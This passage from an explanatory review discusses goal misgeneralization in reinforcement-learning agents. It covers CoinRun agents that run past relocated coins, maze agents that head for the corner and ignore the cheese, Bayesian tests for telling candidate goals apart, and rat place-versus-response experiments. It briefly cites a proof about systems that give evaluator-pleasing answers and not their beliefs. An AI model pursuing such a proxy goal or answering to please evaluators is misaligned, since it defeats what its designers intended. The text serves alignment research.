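Orseau and colleagues tried the method on more varied paths. It still classified a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away as an agent, because few devices would have reached the balloon at all. It classified systems that ran in circles or turned at every wall as devices. Another path led towards one balloon and then turned back to a different one. The agent explanation scored 30.3 for this path when the candidates included agents that switch goals and 92.1 when they didn't, compared with 64.5 for the device explanation, where a lower score means a better fit. Langosco and colleagues left out goal switching, so with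 their settings an agent that heads for a corner and then turns back for the cheese might look as if it had lost its competence.

The result can also depend heavily on how many goals are on the list. Take a straight run of 19 steps to the right through empty cells, ending at a possible goal, with only one best move at each step. In the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the right goal gives this path a likelihood of 1/20. The device mixture gives it

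$$\frac{3!\;19!}{22!} = \frac{6}{20 \times 21 \times 22} \approx 0.00065.$$

If there are 4 equally likely goals, the agent mixture is about 0.0125, and the probability that the runner is an agent is 0.95. For the same path with 400 equally likely goals, the agent mixture falls to about 0.000125 and the probability to 0.16. This is a problem for direction goals, because "keep going right" also describes a simple device very well.

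Calculating the mixtures soon becomes impractical because the method needs the best moves for every candidate goal. This is feasible when the goals are squares on a small grid. In CoinRun, however, the observation is a picture, and nobody can list all the reward functions that might depend on it or say how probable each one is. Langosco and colleagues say it is also intractable in practice to train a separate agent for each possible reward and compare its paths with the observed one. They validated their definition on scripted paths and judged their trained CoinRun and maze agents by simpler means, such as where the agents went.

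*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more broadly that tests of this kind assume one can enumerate the possible goals, and that they measure how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. Orseau and colleagues accept much of this, since they call the probability subjective and let it depend on the observer's prior knowledge. The objection is a good reason not to read 0.9999 as a measurement of how goal-directed a policy is. It applies less to comparing two named goals, such as "go to the old square" and "go to the cheese", because they would lead the mouse to different places.

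### How evidence from several levels adds up

For two named goals, the calculation is much simpler. Suppose an agent has either an object goal or a location goal, and one considers them equally likely at first. In a test level with the object somewhere new, the agent goes to the object. This outcome has a probability of 0.9 under the object goal and 0.1 under the location goal, since even a location-seeker may run into the object by accident. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 9. After one such level the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the object goal. After three independent levels with the same result, they are

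$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9^3 = 729$$

to 1. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same multiplication to combine demonstrations from different environments. It is valid if, once the goal and the environments are given, the outcome in one environment says nothing more about the outcome in another.

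Now suppose that the object is in its usual place. Both goals predict with a probability of 0.9 that the agent will reach it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. After $n$ such levels the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.9}\right)^n = 1$$

to 1, whether $n$ is 3 or 100,000. A perfect score on more levels of this kind is good evidence of competence, but it is no evidence about which of the two goals the agent has.

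Many levels fall between these extremes. In the open room with the cheese in the middle, a perfect cheese-seeker always gets the cheese and a corner-seeker gets it two times in three. Each success therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the cheese-seeker by 1.5, and it would take 17 successes to pass 729 to 1. But a single failure would rule out a perfect cheese-seeker.

A capability failure can stop a good level from providing evidence about the agent's goal. If the agent falls into a chasm before the routes to the two goals split, and is equally likely to do so under either goal, the odds don't change. Failures can also mean that results from different levels aren't independent. Suppose all three test levels put the object behind the agent, and the agent has never learned to turn round. It will miss the object three times for the same reason, and multiplying the three ratios would treat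 one missing skill as three independent pieces of evidence about its goal. Varying the layout and the object's direction reduces this risk.

### A level for every pair of explanations

The same arithmetic gives a rule for designing a set of tests. For goals $i$ and $j$ and outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_n$ in $n$ independent levels,

$$\frac{P(i \mid o_1,\dots,o_n)}{P(j \mid o_1,\dots,o_n)} = \frac{P(i)}{P(j)} \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{P(o_k \mid i)}{P(o_k \mid j)}.$$

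If two goals give the same probabilities for every outcome in every level, each result multiplies the odds between them by 1, so the odds never change. Each pair of goals therefore needs at least one level where their predictions differ. One such level is enough in principle, because results from independent variants of it will on average favour the goal whose predictions are correct.

Five explanations make ten pairs. Moving only the object, as in the earlier grid example, separates four of these pairs, and the other six need some other change. One level can separate all ten if each explanation predicts a different outcome, as in the last row of that example's table. If each level has only two possible outcomes, at least three levels are needed, because two levels can produce only four different patterns of results.

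The rule applies only to explanations that someone has listed, and no finite set of levels can exclude every conceivable goal. If an agent goes to the coin in every test level, the goal "go to the coin in those levels and to the end wall in all others" fits the results just as well as "go to the coin". This contrived goal is refuted if the agent also goes to the coin in a new level, but adding that level to the goal's list of exceptions makes it fit again.

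Such goals are easy to write down but hard to learn, since a network would need to be able to recognise the test levels before it had seen them. That is a reason to give them a very low prior probability. Results that both goals predict equally well won't raise that probability relative to the simple goal's. Drawing the levels at random also helps. If a contrived goal departs from the object goal in 5 per cent of levels, the chance that 59 random levels include none of these is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 per cent. This calculation doesn't cover levels that the random generator can't produce.

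Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a fixed collection of environments. Their bound on how badly an inferred reward will perform in a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks as the observer collects more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

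In some settings, nobody can build a level that tells the two goals apart. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that answer questions about facts their developers can't observe. One system reports what it believes, and another gives the answers that human evaluators would accept as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both systems get the same feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest one. In a maze, by contrast, an experimenter can see both the mouse and the cheese, and can build a distinguishing level as soon as somebody thinks of the rival goal.

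### Choosing environments on purpose

An experimenter can pick levels at random or choose ones that will separate the remaining explanations. Amin and Singh compared these approaches in simulated 10 by 10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1. Their algorithm sampled ten wall layouts at a time and chose the one that would eliminate the most reward functions in the worst case. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. It reached that method's 25-maze result after only 16 mazes. With a single maze, the lowest error was more than 5.

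Kleine Buening and colleagues choose the maze where the current estimate of the reward is likely to lead to the worst performance. In their example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the expert always visits the same goal and the other two remain unknown. Three mazes chosen this way were enough to find all three goals, while three random ones weren't. In unseen continuous mazes, training on chosen environments led to a score of 71, against 53 for random environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's. But chosen environments gave no advantage in unseen versions of two tasks with simulated running and hopping bodies.

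The random mazes of Kleine Buening and colleagues included some in which the expert couldn't reach any goal, and they say that these yield no information. Villin and colleagues found that their own method often selected such mazes. Their simulated expert chooses at random between equally good moves, so if it wanders evenly around a maze with every goal walled off, the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. A similar test might help with a trained mouse. If the cheese is visible but out of reach and the mouse still goes straight to the top-right corner, the corner probably attracts it independently of the cheese. Aimless wandering would be harder to interpret, because trained networks don't necessarily choose evenly between equally good options.

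Villin and colleagues tested their method for choosing between environments on 100 random mazes. One version needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes with 100 demonstrations. The gain depended on how much the environments differed. Choosing between them had no benefit when they all revealed the same information about the reward.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to people's preferences. The system shows a person two robot paths, asks which is better and updates its estimate of what the person values. To prepare a question, it samples several reward functions that are still plausible and works out the best path for each. It then looks for the pair whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search changes the environment, for instance by moving objects on a table or changing the surface of a road, to find a setting where the person's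 answer would be even more informative.

In simulations of a lunar lander, a robot arm and a delivery robot, CRED learned rewards more accurately than a version of itself that tried the same number of random environments. A simpler method with random environments remained competitive on the delivery task. Tung and colleagues then compared CRED with this simpler method in a study with 25 people, who each answered six questions per task with each method. The median correlation between the learned and the correct rewards was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with the simpler method for the robot arm, and 0.78 and 0.57 for the delivery robot. The difference for the arm was not statistically significant. The simpler method generated its paths at random as well as its environments, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of environment. CRED's nested search also takes a lot of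 computation.

These methods reduce the number of demonstrations needed from people, which take a lot of effort to produce. Running a trained agent through another thousand simulated levels takes very little effort, so efficiency matters less there. But random levels can still be a poor choice if they rarely separate the goals in question. In Amin and Singh's experiment, the methods that chose mazes at random seemed to stop improving after a while, perhaps because typical mazes provided no further information.

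## Place, direction and turn in rat maze experiments

In the 1940s psychologists began to build mazes that could distinguish between two theories of what a rat learns when it gets better at finding food. Clark Hull thought that the rat learns responses, in which a stimulus, such as the sight of a junction, comes to trigger a movement, such as a right turn, because that movement has led to food there before. Edward Tolman thought that the rat learns how things in its surroundings relate to one another, and uses this knowledge, which he called a cognitive map, to work out a way to the food. Both theories predict that a rat will learn to find food that is always in the same arm of a maze, so an experiment that kept the food in one arm couldn't decide between them.

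Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, recounts three tendencies that Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish thought in 1946 a rat might acquire from training. The rat might tend to run along paths with certain features, such as a pattern of knotholes in the wood, to turn right at the junction, or to head for the place where the food is, for instance under the window. They dismissed the first because earlier experiments suggested that rats find it hard to use cues inside a maze. The remaining two were the turn, a very short route response, and the place, a location goal in the coordinates of the room. But a rat can find a point in the room only from the things around it, so "place" in this literature also covers much of what would count as a landmark goal.

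### The place task and the response task

Tolman and his colleagues used a maze shaped like a plus sign. The rat started in the north or south arm, and the food was at the end of the east or west arm. A rat that started in the north ran south towards the junction, so west was on its right. For a rat that started in the south, west was on its left.

In the place task, the food is always in the same arm, say the west one, and the rat starts sometimes in the north and sometimes in the south. A rat that always turns right will miss the food whenever it starts in the south. In the response task, the food is in the west arm when the rat starts in the north and in the east arm when it starts in the south. A rat that always turns right now finds the food every time, but one that always goes to the west arm misses it whenever it starts in the south.

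The rats learned the place task much faster. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can acquire both dispositions, but that heading for the goal is simpler and more primitive.

Each task rewards only one of the two solutions, so the comparison shows how easily rats learn each solution when only that one works. It doesn't directly show what they learn when both solutions work, as they do for an agent whose reward never moves.

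### The dual-solution task

In 1948, Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, designed a task with McCutchan that rats could solve by learning either the place or the turn, because they always started in the same arm and always found the food in the same arm. The surroundings were uniform except for a reflective disc, ten inches across, just outside the maze. After training, the experimenters ran a probe trial, a single test under changed conditions, in which they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. A rat that located the food by the disc should choose the opposite arm, while a rat that had learned a turn should make the same turn as before.

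Most of the rats made the same turn. Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that the response disposition was the stronger one under their conditions, contrary to what Tolman had found.

As Goodman points out, the single disc makes this probe a poor test of place learning. A rat that follows the disc may have learned only to run towards it, which Hull could have counted as a response to a stimulus. The disc could equally be an object goal. The probe can therefore distinguish a learned turn from behaviour that depends on the disc, but it can't show whether the rat uses the disc to locate a place or runs towards it as a beacon.

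Later versions surround the maze with many objects, which stay in place when the experimenter moves the rat's start to the opposite arm. Experimenters make the same change with artificial agents. A rat that has learned to run from the north arm to food in the west arm has been turning right. When it starts from the south, turning right again takes it east, while returning to the old place requires a left turn. d'Isa, Comi and Leocani (2021), in *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol*, describe an equivalent probe in which the experimenter turns a T-shaped maze by 180 degrees and leaves everything around it in place. The experimenter also wipes the maze with an ethanol solution so that the rat can't follow a smell.

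### Why a fixed maze can't separate place from direction

A rat that starts from the south and goes west may be heading for the place where it used to find food, or it may just be going west. Tolman's place task has the same ambiguity, because the food was always in one compass direction from the junction. Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton (2007), in *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation*, note that navigating to a place and navigating in a direction may look identical unless the experimenter does something like move the apparatus within the room.

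Rotating a maze around its centre doesn't separate place from direction. In *The impact of fornix lesions in rats on spatial learning tasks*, Dumont, Amin and colleagues (2015) turned a cross-shaped maze by 90, 180 or 270 degrees after every trial, so that rats couldn't recognise the rewarded arm by marks or smells. But the junction stayed in the middle of the room, so whichever arm pointed west still ended at the same spot. They therefore call the task "place/direction learning".

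To separate place from direction, the experimenter has to slide the maze. Suppose each arm is 1 metre long and a rat has learned to run from the north arm to food at the end of the west arm. If the experimenter slides the whole maze 2 metres west, the end of the east arm is now where the food used to be.

| Test | Place | Direction | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: start in the north | West arm | West arm | West arm |
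| Start in the south, maze not moved | West arm | West arm | East arm |
| Start in the north, maze moved | East arm | West arm | West arm |
| Start in the south, maze moved | East arm | West arm | East arm |

When a rat has only two arms to choose from, separating the explanations requires two of these three tests, and any two are enough. The usual dual-solution probe is the test in the second row, so a rat that is classified as a place learner on that probe could instead have learned a direction.

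### Sliding the maze

In 1949, Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews ran an experiment that separated place, direction and turn. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008) describe its design in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*. Between trials, the experimenters moved a T-maze about the room, rotated it, or both, and chose the baited arm so that only one kind of solution worked every time. For three groups of rats, the food was always on the same side of the junction, but its compass direction and its place in the room varied. For two groups, it was always in the same compass direction, such as east, but the turn and the place varied. For one group, it was always at the same place in the room, but the turn and the direction varied.

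Rats made the fewest errors when they could rely on a turn or a direction, and the most when they had to rely on place. Blodgett and his colleagues concluded that place contributes almost nothing to performance in a T-maze compared with direction and turn. On this account, Tolman's rats had learned their task quickly because they could solve it by always going in one direction.

Place learning may have been so hard because the rats didn't know where they were starting from. To go east, a rat only needs to know which way it is facing, but to reach a fixed spot it also needs to know its own position. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Skinner and others in which rats learned a place as well as a direction once they could easily tell the starting points apart. The experimenters had moved the starting points further apart and carried the rats to them along paths of different lengths.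 Experiments by Peckford also support this explanation. When the room went dark just before the rats entered the maze, they still did well if the correct choice depended on the orientation of the start, but did worse if it depended on its location. Rats that entered a room that was already dark had trouble with both.

A rat that learned places slowly in these experiments may therefore have lacked information rather than preferred directions. The experiment by Blodgett and his colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because, like Tolman's, it measured what rats could learn when they had to.

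Another way to get the effect of sliding a maze is to put two mazes side by side. Dumont and colleagues placed two T-mazes on a table so that the east arm of maze A touched the west arm of maze B. A rat first ran in one maze with only one arm open, then had a free choice in the other, where it found food if it went in the opposite direction. If the first run led into the east arm of A, the correct choice was the west arm of B, which ends at almost the same spot, so a rat that avoids the place it has just visited would choose wrongly. If the first run led into the west arm of A, the correct choice was the east arm of B, on the far side of the table, so avoiding the old place would not cause an error. Comparing the two kinds of trial can reveal whether rats tend to avoid places they have just visited. It can't separate direction from turn, because the rats enter both mazes facing the same way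 and the opposite direction is always the opposite turn.

### Moving the pool

Most modern work on place learning uses the Morris water task instead of a maze with arms. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. The pool and platform stay in place, and the rat starts from several points around the edge, so no fixed sequence of turns will work. Researchers generally took rats' success at this task as evidence that they find the platform by its position among the objects in the room, but the platform is also always in the same part of the pool.

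Hamilton and colleagues put a pool 1.5 metres wide on rollers. After training, they removed the platform and moved the pool by its radius, 75 centimetres. The platform's old position in the room was now in the opposite quadrant of the pool, and its old position relative to the pool was 75 centimetres away. The rats started equally far from both positions.

In the longest experiment, 16 rats had 240 training trials, about six times the usual number, with a probe after every 60. On all four probes, the eight rats whose pool stayed in place swam first to the true position, while the eight whose pool had moved swam first to the corresponding position in the pool. The rats whose pool had moved treated the true position much as the other rats treated a part of the pool where there had never been a platform. The same laboratory had already found this preference after 8 and after 36 trials.

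Changing the training made little difference. When the platform moved to a new position after every fourth trial, six of eight rats still went to the corresponding position in the pool. Hamilton and colleagues then tried to teach the place directly by moving the pool back and forth between two positions while the platform stayed at one spot in the room. The rats learned to swim to it quickly. But when the pool was in a third position, only two of eight went to that spot first. The other six went to a part of the pool that had been correct for one of the two training positions.

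These six rats had apparently learned a separate solution for each pool position rather than the single place that was correct for both. An experimenter who tested only the two familiar positions would have seen seven of the eight rats go straight to the platform's location and might have concluded that they knew the place. After training with four pool positions, however, six of eight rats went first to the correct place in the room when the pool was moved somewhere new. They took longer to find the platform during training than a comparison group whose platform was always in the same part of the moving pool.

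Filling the pool almost to the brim was the only procedure that led rats to prefer the place without being taught to. This left 4 centimetres of wall visible instead of 22, with clear plastic above it to keep the rats in. Six of eight rats then went first to the true position. The preference faded with more training. In a follow-up, *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, Hamilton, Akers and colleagues gave separate groups of eight rats different amounts of training in the full pool before moving it. Seven rats preferred the true place after 12 trials, four after 24 and none after 36. Their speed at finding the platform had levelled off by about the twelfth trial, so the change wasn't visible in their training performance.

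People behave similarly in a computer version of the task. In *Control of rodent and human spatial navigation by room and apparatus cues*, Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) trained 24 students to find a hidden platform in a virtual pool, and 18 learned to take direct paths. With the pool in its original position, nine out of nine went to the platform's true place in the room, but after the pool moved, seven out of nine went to the corresponding position in the pool. When the researchers removed all the pool's visible features, people mostly went to the true place.

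### A direction in the room or a place in the pool

Hamilton and colleagues call the usual behaviour "directional responding", but the pool experiments don't establish a direction goal the way a sliding T-maze could. A rat can solve a T-maze just by always going east, whereas the rats in the pool started from several sides and the right heading depended on where they started.

They have offered two explanations. In the first, the rat uses objects in the room to set the direction of its swim and the wall of the pool to judge how far out to search. In the second, the rat goes to a particular region of the pool, such as the part nearest the chalkboard, and uses the room only to identify that region, because a round pool looks the same from every side. That would be a landmark goal, fixed in the reference frame of the pool. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation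 of space* raises the same alternative.

The second explanation seems to fit better. In one experiment, rats learned the general task in another room, then sat on the platform in the test room for two minutes at a time without ever swimming there. After the pool was moved, 12 of 16 still went first to the corresponding position in the pool. The preference was modest, but these rats had had no chance to learn which way to swim. The second explanation also accounts more easily for the results with the full pool. If the room alone set the direction, a lower wall should not change it, but most rats set off for a different place.

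The results of moving the pool are therefore strong evidence, at least under the standard conditions, that the rats aren't swimming to a fixed location in the room. The results don't show whether the rats are swimming in a direction or to a position relative to the pool wall, because either way their destination would shift with the pool.

### How the controversy ended

The dispute between Tolman's and Hull's followers lasted about a decade and produced evidence for both sides. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed this evidence and concluded that rats use all the relevant cues and are not by nature either place learners or response learners. How much each kind of cue matters depends on how much of it there is and on what the animal can sense. Restle thought further attempts to classify rats as one or the other would be fruitless, and within a few years hardly anyone was making them.

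Tolman had partly anticipated this. In 1948 he suggested that rats form a narrow map, good for one path and little else, when they have too few cues, too much practice on the original path, or too strong a motivation or frustration. Goodman's review of later experiments supports much of this list:

- With little training, most rats in the dual-solution task go to the old place when they start from the opposite arm. After extensive training most repeat the turn. In water mazes the order is sometimes reversed.
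- Rats learn places faster than turns when there are many objects around the maze, and turns faster than places when the surroundings are bare. Extra objects can even slow down the learning of a turn, perhaps because they draw the rat back to where it last found food.
- Trials 30 seconds apart favour learning the place task, and gaps of 15 to 30 minutes favour learning the response task.
- Stress, for instance from physical restraint or the smell of a predator, makes rats more likely to repeat the turn.

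According to d'Isa and colleagues, open arms or transparent maze walls let an animal navigate by cues in the room, while high opaque walls encourage it to rely on its own turns.

In most of these findings, the "place" responses may be direction responses, because the usual probe moves only the start and so cannot separate the two. Hamilton and colleagues point out in the full-pool study that the well-known shift from place to turn may therefore be a shift from direction to turn. They suggest that their own result may be the first clear case of animals that begin with a true place response and later change to another kind.

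Even without that ambiguity, the result can depend on when the probe is run. *Reversal Learning and Associative Memory Impairments in a BACHD Rat Model* reports probes on days 8, 16 and 23 for rats that had learned to find the correct arm. On day 8, 73 per cent of the healthy rats repeated the turn in both the two-month-old and six-month-old groups. The younger rats still mostly repeated it on the later probes, but 66 per cent of the older ones went to the old place on day 16 and 57 per cent on day 23. This change from turn to place is the opposite of the usual shift. It wasn't statistically significant, so it may be noise, but an experimenter who ran only one probe could not have detected it.

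A rat that repeats its old turn on a probe may also know where the food was, because the probe forces a choice between things it may have learned side by side. In *Place versus response learning revisited*, rats learned a maze with many arms in which both the place and the response led to food. When the researchers rearranged the maze to test each kind of learning separately, well-trained rats showed strong learning of both. Results from the pool that alternated between two positions hint at the same thing. Rats that met the pool in a third position preferred a part of it that had been correct in training, but they still preferred the platform's true location to the remaining comparison spot.

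## Relocating the reward, in testing and in training

The most direct way to test whether an agent seeks the rewarded object is to move the object and see whether the agent still goes to it. Researchers can also move the reward during training to discourage agents from learning the wrong goal.

### Coins in random places

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agents still jumped over chasms and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Shah and colleagues published videos of their own CoinRun agent failing in the same way, running to the end of the level and getting no reward before time runs out.

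Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures separately from goal misgeneralization. A capability failure meant that the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and they measured these failures on levels like those in training. Goal misgeneralization meant that the agent reached the end of a random-coin level without the coin.

An agent that ignores coins will still hit many of them, because they often lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained *CoinRun* agent with an untrained baseline that chose at random, at every step, among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The baseline got the coin in 55.50 per cent of test levels, and the trained agent got it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels.

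Getting a randomly placed coin is weak evidence of an object goal. Suppose a coin-seeker gets the coin in 95 per cent of levels and an agent that only runs right gets it in 59 per cent. Each coin collected multiplies the odds that the agent being tested is a coin-seeker by only about 1.6, while each failure divides them by about 8.

### The invisible coin

The trained agent outperformed the baseline by 3.63 percentage points. With 50,000 levels, this is too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't show that the agent responded to the coin at all. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole difference.

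Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which estimates how often a capable agent would hit the coin if it couldn't see it. An invisible coin can't influence the agent's choices, so the agent can only collect it by accident. Let $m$ be the proportion of random-coin levels in which the agent reaches the end without the coin. If agents completely ignored coins, $m$ would be the same for visible and invisible ones, apart from chance. Instead, the researchers found that

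$$m_{\text{visible}} < m_{\text{invisible}},$$

even for agents that had only ever trained with the coin at the end. So in at least some levels, the sight of the coin seems to have changed what the agent did.

The inequality doesn't show how the coin affected the agent. Perhaps the coin attracted the agent slightly, or only when the coin was just ahead, as it always is in training. A coin in an unfamiliar place might also have disrupted the agent's running. Agents that die before the end don't count towards $m$, so if seeing the coin led to more deaths, $m$ would fall even if the agent collected no extra coins.

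When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found almost no effect. Their agent had a memory, learned with V-MPO instead of PPO, and trained on levels from a pool of about 100 million. They averaged ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each. The agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it ran into coins by chance.

These two results may be compatible, because the average reward counts coins collected while $m$ also depends on deaths. The two kinds of agent may also have learned slightly different things. Either way, the coin had much less influence on these agents than whatever took them to the end of the level.

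Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs of the coin inside the network. They ran a CoinRun agent on 1,000 test levels and let an expert take over whenever the agent's choice of action was uncertain. The expert took over mostly at the far right wall, where the coin would have been in training, and rarely when the agent came across the relocated coin.

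They then trained two controllers to decide when the expert should take over. One received the screen image and called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the output of the agent's second-to-last layer and called the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

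This goes further than the evidence. A controller might not use information about the coin if watching for ledges works well enough, but earlier layers might still represent the coin. Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector in the network of an agent that runs past relocated coins unless it happens to hit them, so detecting coins is evidently not enough to make an agent seek them.

Another possible reason the agent misses the coin is that it never learned to turn round. In one test level, Armstrong and colleagues' agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. Coins are never behind the agent in training, so perhaps it would have gone back for this one if it had learned how.

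Their second agent makes this less likely. After the usual training, the ACE algorithm compared images from 50 random-coin levels with reward information from the original levels. It produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin", and a person could pick the right one from a pair of pictures. The agent then trained on random-coin levels for 100,000 steps using this estimated reward, without receiving the real one there. It went back for the coin in the same situation and got it in 71.70 per cent of test levels. Since the standard agent trained for 200 million steps, going back for a coin seems to take very little extra learning. The comparison isn't perfect, because ACE is proprietary and its agent used the last two pictures as input.

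### Cheese away from the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran the same kind of test in mazes. In their Maze I environment, each level is a new computer-generated maze, and in training the cheese is always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

The mouse had to find its way through mazes it had never seen, so this was not a capability failure. Relocating the reward can have a different result if training never varies the layout. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a test in DistShift, a small grid with lava. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava always in the same place. The policy was a human-readable decision tree, which already suggested that the agent had learned to solve only this exact layout. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got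 stuck.

This result looks more like a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing any goal. The thesis, however, treats it as goal misgeneralization.

### Explanations that survive

An agent that competently moves past the relocated object doesn't have a simple object goal but, as in the earlier grid example, this behaviour doesn't rule out the other explanations. In CoinRun, the agent could still have a direction goal or a landmark goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that moving towards a tall, left-facing wall would explain the behaviour in this test. In Maze I, the mouse could be heading for the corner of the maze or for the top right of the picture. If all the mazes were the same size, it could also have a location goal.

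Relocating the reward can't separate these goals because the agent would still head to the same destination whether it relied on the start, the walls or the view. This test also may not rule out an object goal that applies only in certain situations, such as when the coin is just ahead. At least one maze network sometimes goes to the cheese, as the section on combined location and object goals describes.

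### Training with relocated rewards

If an agent misses the coin because the coin never moved in training, an obvious remedy is to move it in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different proportions of random-coin levels. When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins (2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000), the agents went to the end without the coin far less often, and higher proportions helped further. The experiment didn't test proportions between 0 and 2 per cent, so a smaller proportion might have been enough.

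Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels changes which policies earn the most reward. An agent that runs right still gets full reward in the other 98 per cent, but in the random levels it sometimes passes the coin and gets nothing. An agent that seeks the coin gets the reward in both kinds of level. Its average reward is therefore slightly higher, which favours it in training.

Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could be instead of how often it moved. They chose a horizontal position for each coin, then dropped it until it landed on something solid. In one condition, every training coin was in the rightmost 20 per cent of its level. These agents still collected coins anywhere else in new levels.

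This is good evidence of an object goal, because an agent that had learned to go to the last part of the level and look for a coin there should have run past coins near the start. However, the agent's limited view may have made this result easier to get. A CoinRun agent normally sees only its immediate surroundings, so a coin on a platform can look much the same near the start of a level as near its end. The network would need other cues to treat the two coins differently.

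Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in Maze I, with less success. They placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top-right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. With larger regions, the agents did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

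This is surprising because going to the corner no longer earns full reward in these mazes. With a region of size 5, the cheese can be in any open square of a five-by-five block, so a mouse that stops at the corner will often miss it. But heading for the top right still takes the mouse through most of a large maze, so training may favour the mixture of corner-seeking and cheese-seeking described earlier. The share of the maze that the region covers also depends on maze size, since a five-by-five block fills all of a very small maze but only a 25th of a 25-by-25 one.

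The maze network's input also shows the whole maze, including whether the cheese is in the top right or the bottom left, so the network can respond differently in the two cases. This may be why a small range of positions was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze. The training algorithms and networks differed too, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the maze experiment with regions up to size 10 and shorter training runs of 75 million steps. Every agent got the maximum reward in training. Agents trained with small regions again failed to find cheese elsewhere, while larger regions made the learned goal generalise better.

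They also tested a remedy for cases where the designers can't change the training mazes. Two-thirds of the way through training, they showed examples of the agent's behaviour to the language model GPT-4. In 80 per cent of queries, its responses noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and used GPT-4 to choose the better run from each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it as the reward for the rest of the training, which still took place in the original mazes.

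This improved the agents' results in the random-cheese mazes for seven of the region sizes, most of all for size 4. It made no difference for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. A reward model can penalise a mouse for going to the corner instead of the cheese only if some of the training mazes have the cheese outside the corner.

### When relocated rewards are rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many relocated rewards an agent needs, using their environment Cheese in the Corner, a simplified version of Maze I. The maze is a 13-by-13 grid inside a border, and each cell has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall. The mouse starts in a random free cell, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. The cheese's usual corner is now the top left.

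The researchers used two level generators. One always put the cheese in the corner. The other put it in a random free cell, which usually makes the level distinguishing, meaning that a perfect corner-seeker can do badly on the true goal. They trained agents on mixtures in which the second generator supplied a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels, with $\alpha$ set to 0, 1 or values from 0.00001 to 0.1. They then tested the agents on 256 levels from the second generator.

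With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, the thresholds mentioned earlier correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.1 here and about 0.01 in Cheese on a Dish, where the dish is the proxy. Agents trained with lower values were still competent. They nearly always got the cheese when it was in the corner, but they also went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

The 10 per cent threshold for the corner is higher than the CoinRun experiment would suggest, since relocating the reward in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference there. The environments differ in too many ways to say why, but relocating a few per cent of rewards is not always enough.

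Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why rare levels may fail to correct an agent. Let $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ on the true goal $R$ when the levels come from the distribution $\Lambda$. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are C-distinguishing, as are a larger fraction $\beta$ of the levels in later use. The rest are non-distinguishing.

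Real training doesn't find the best possible policy, so suppose it stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

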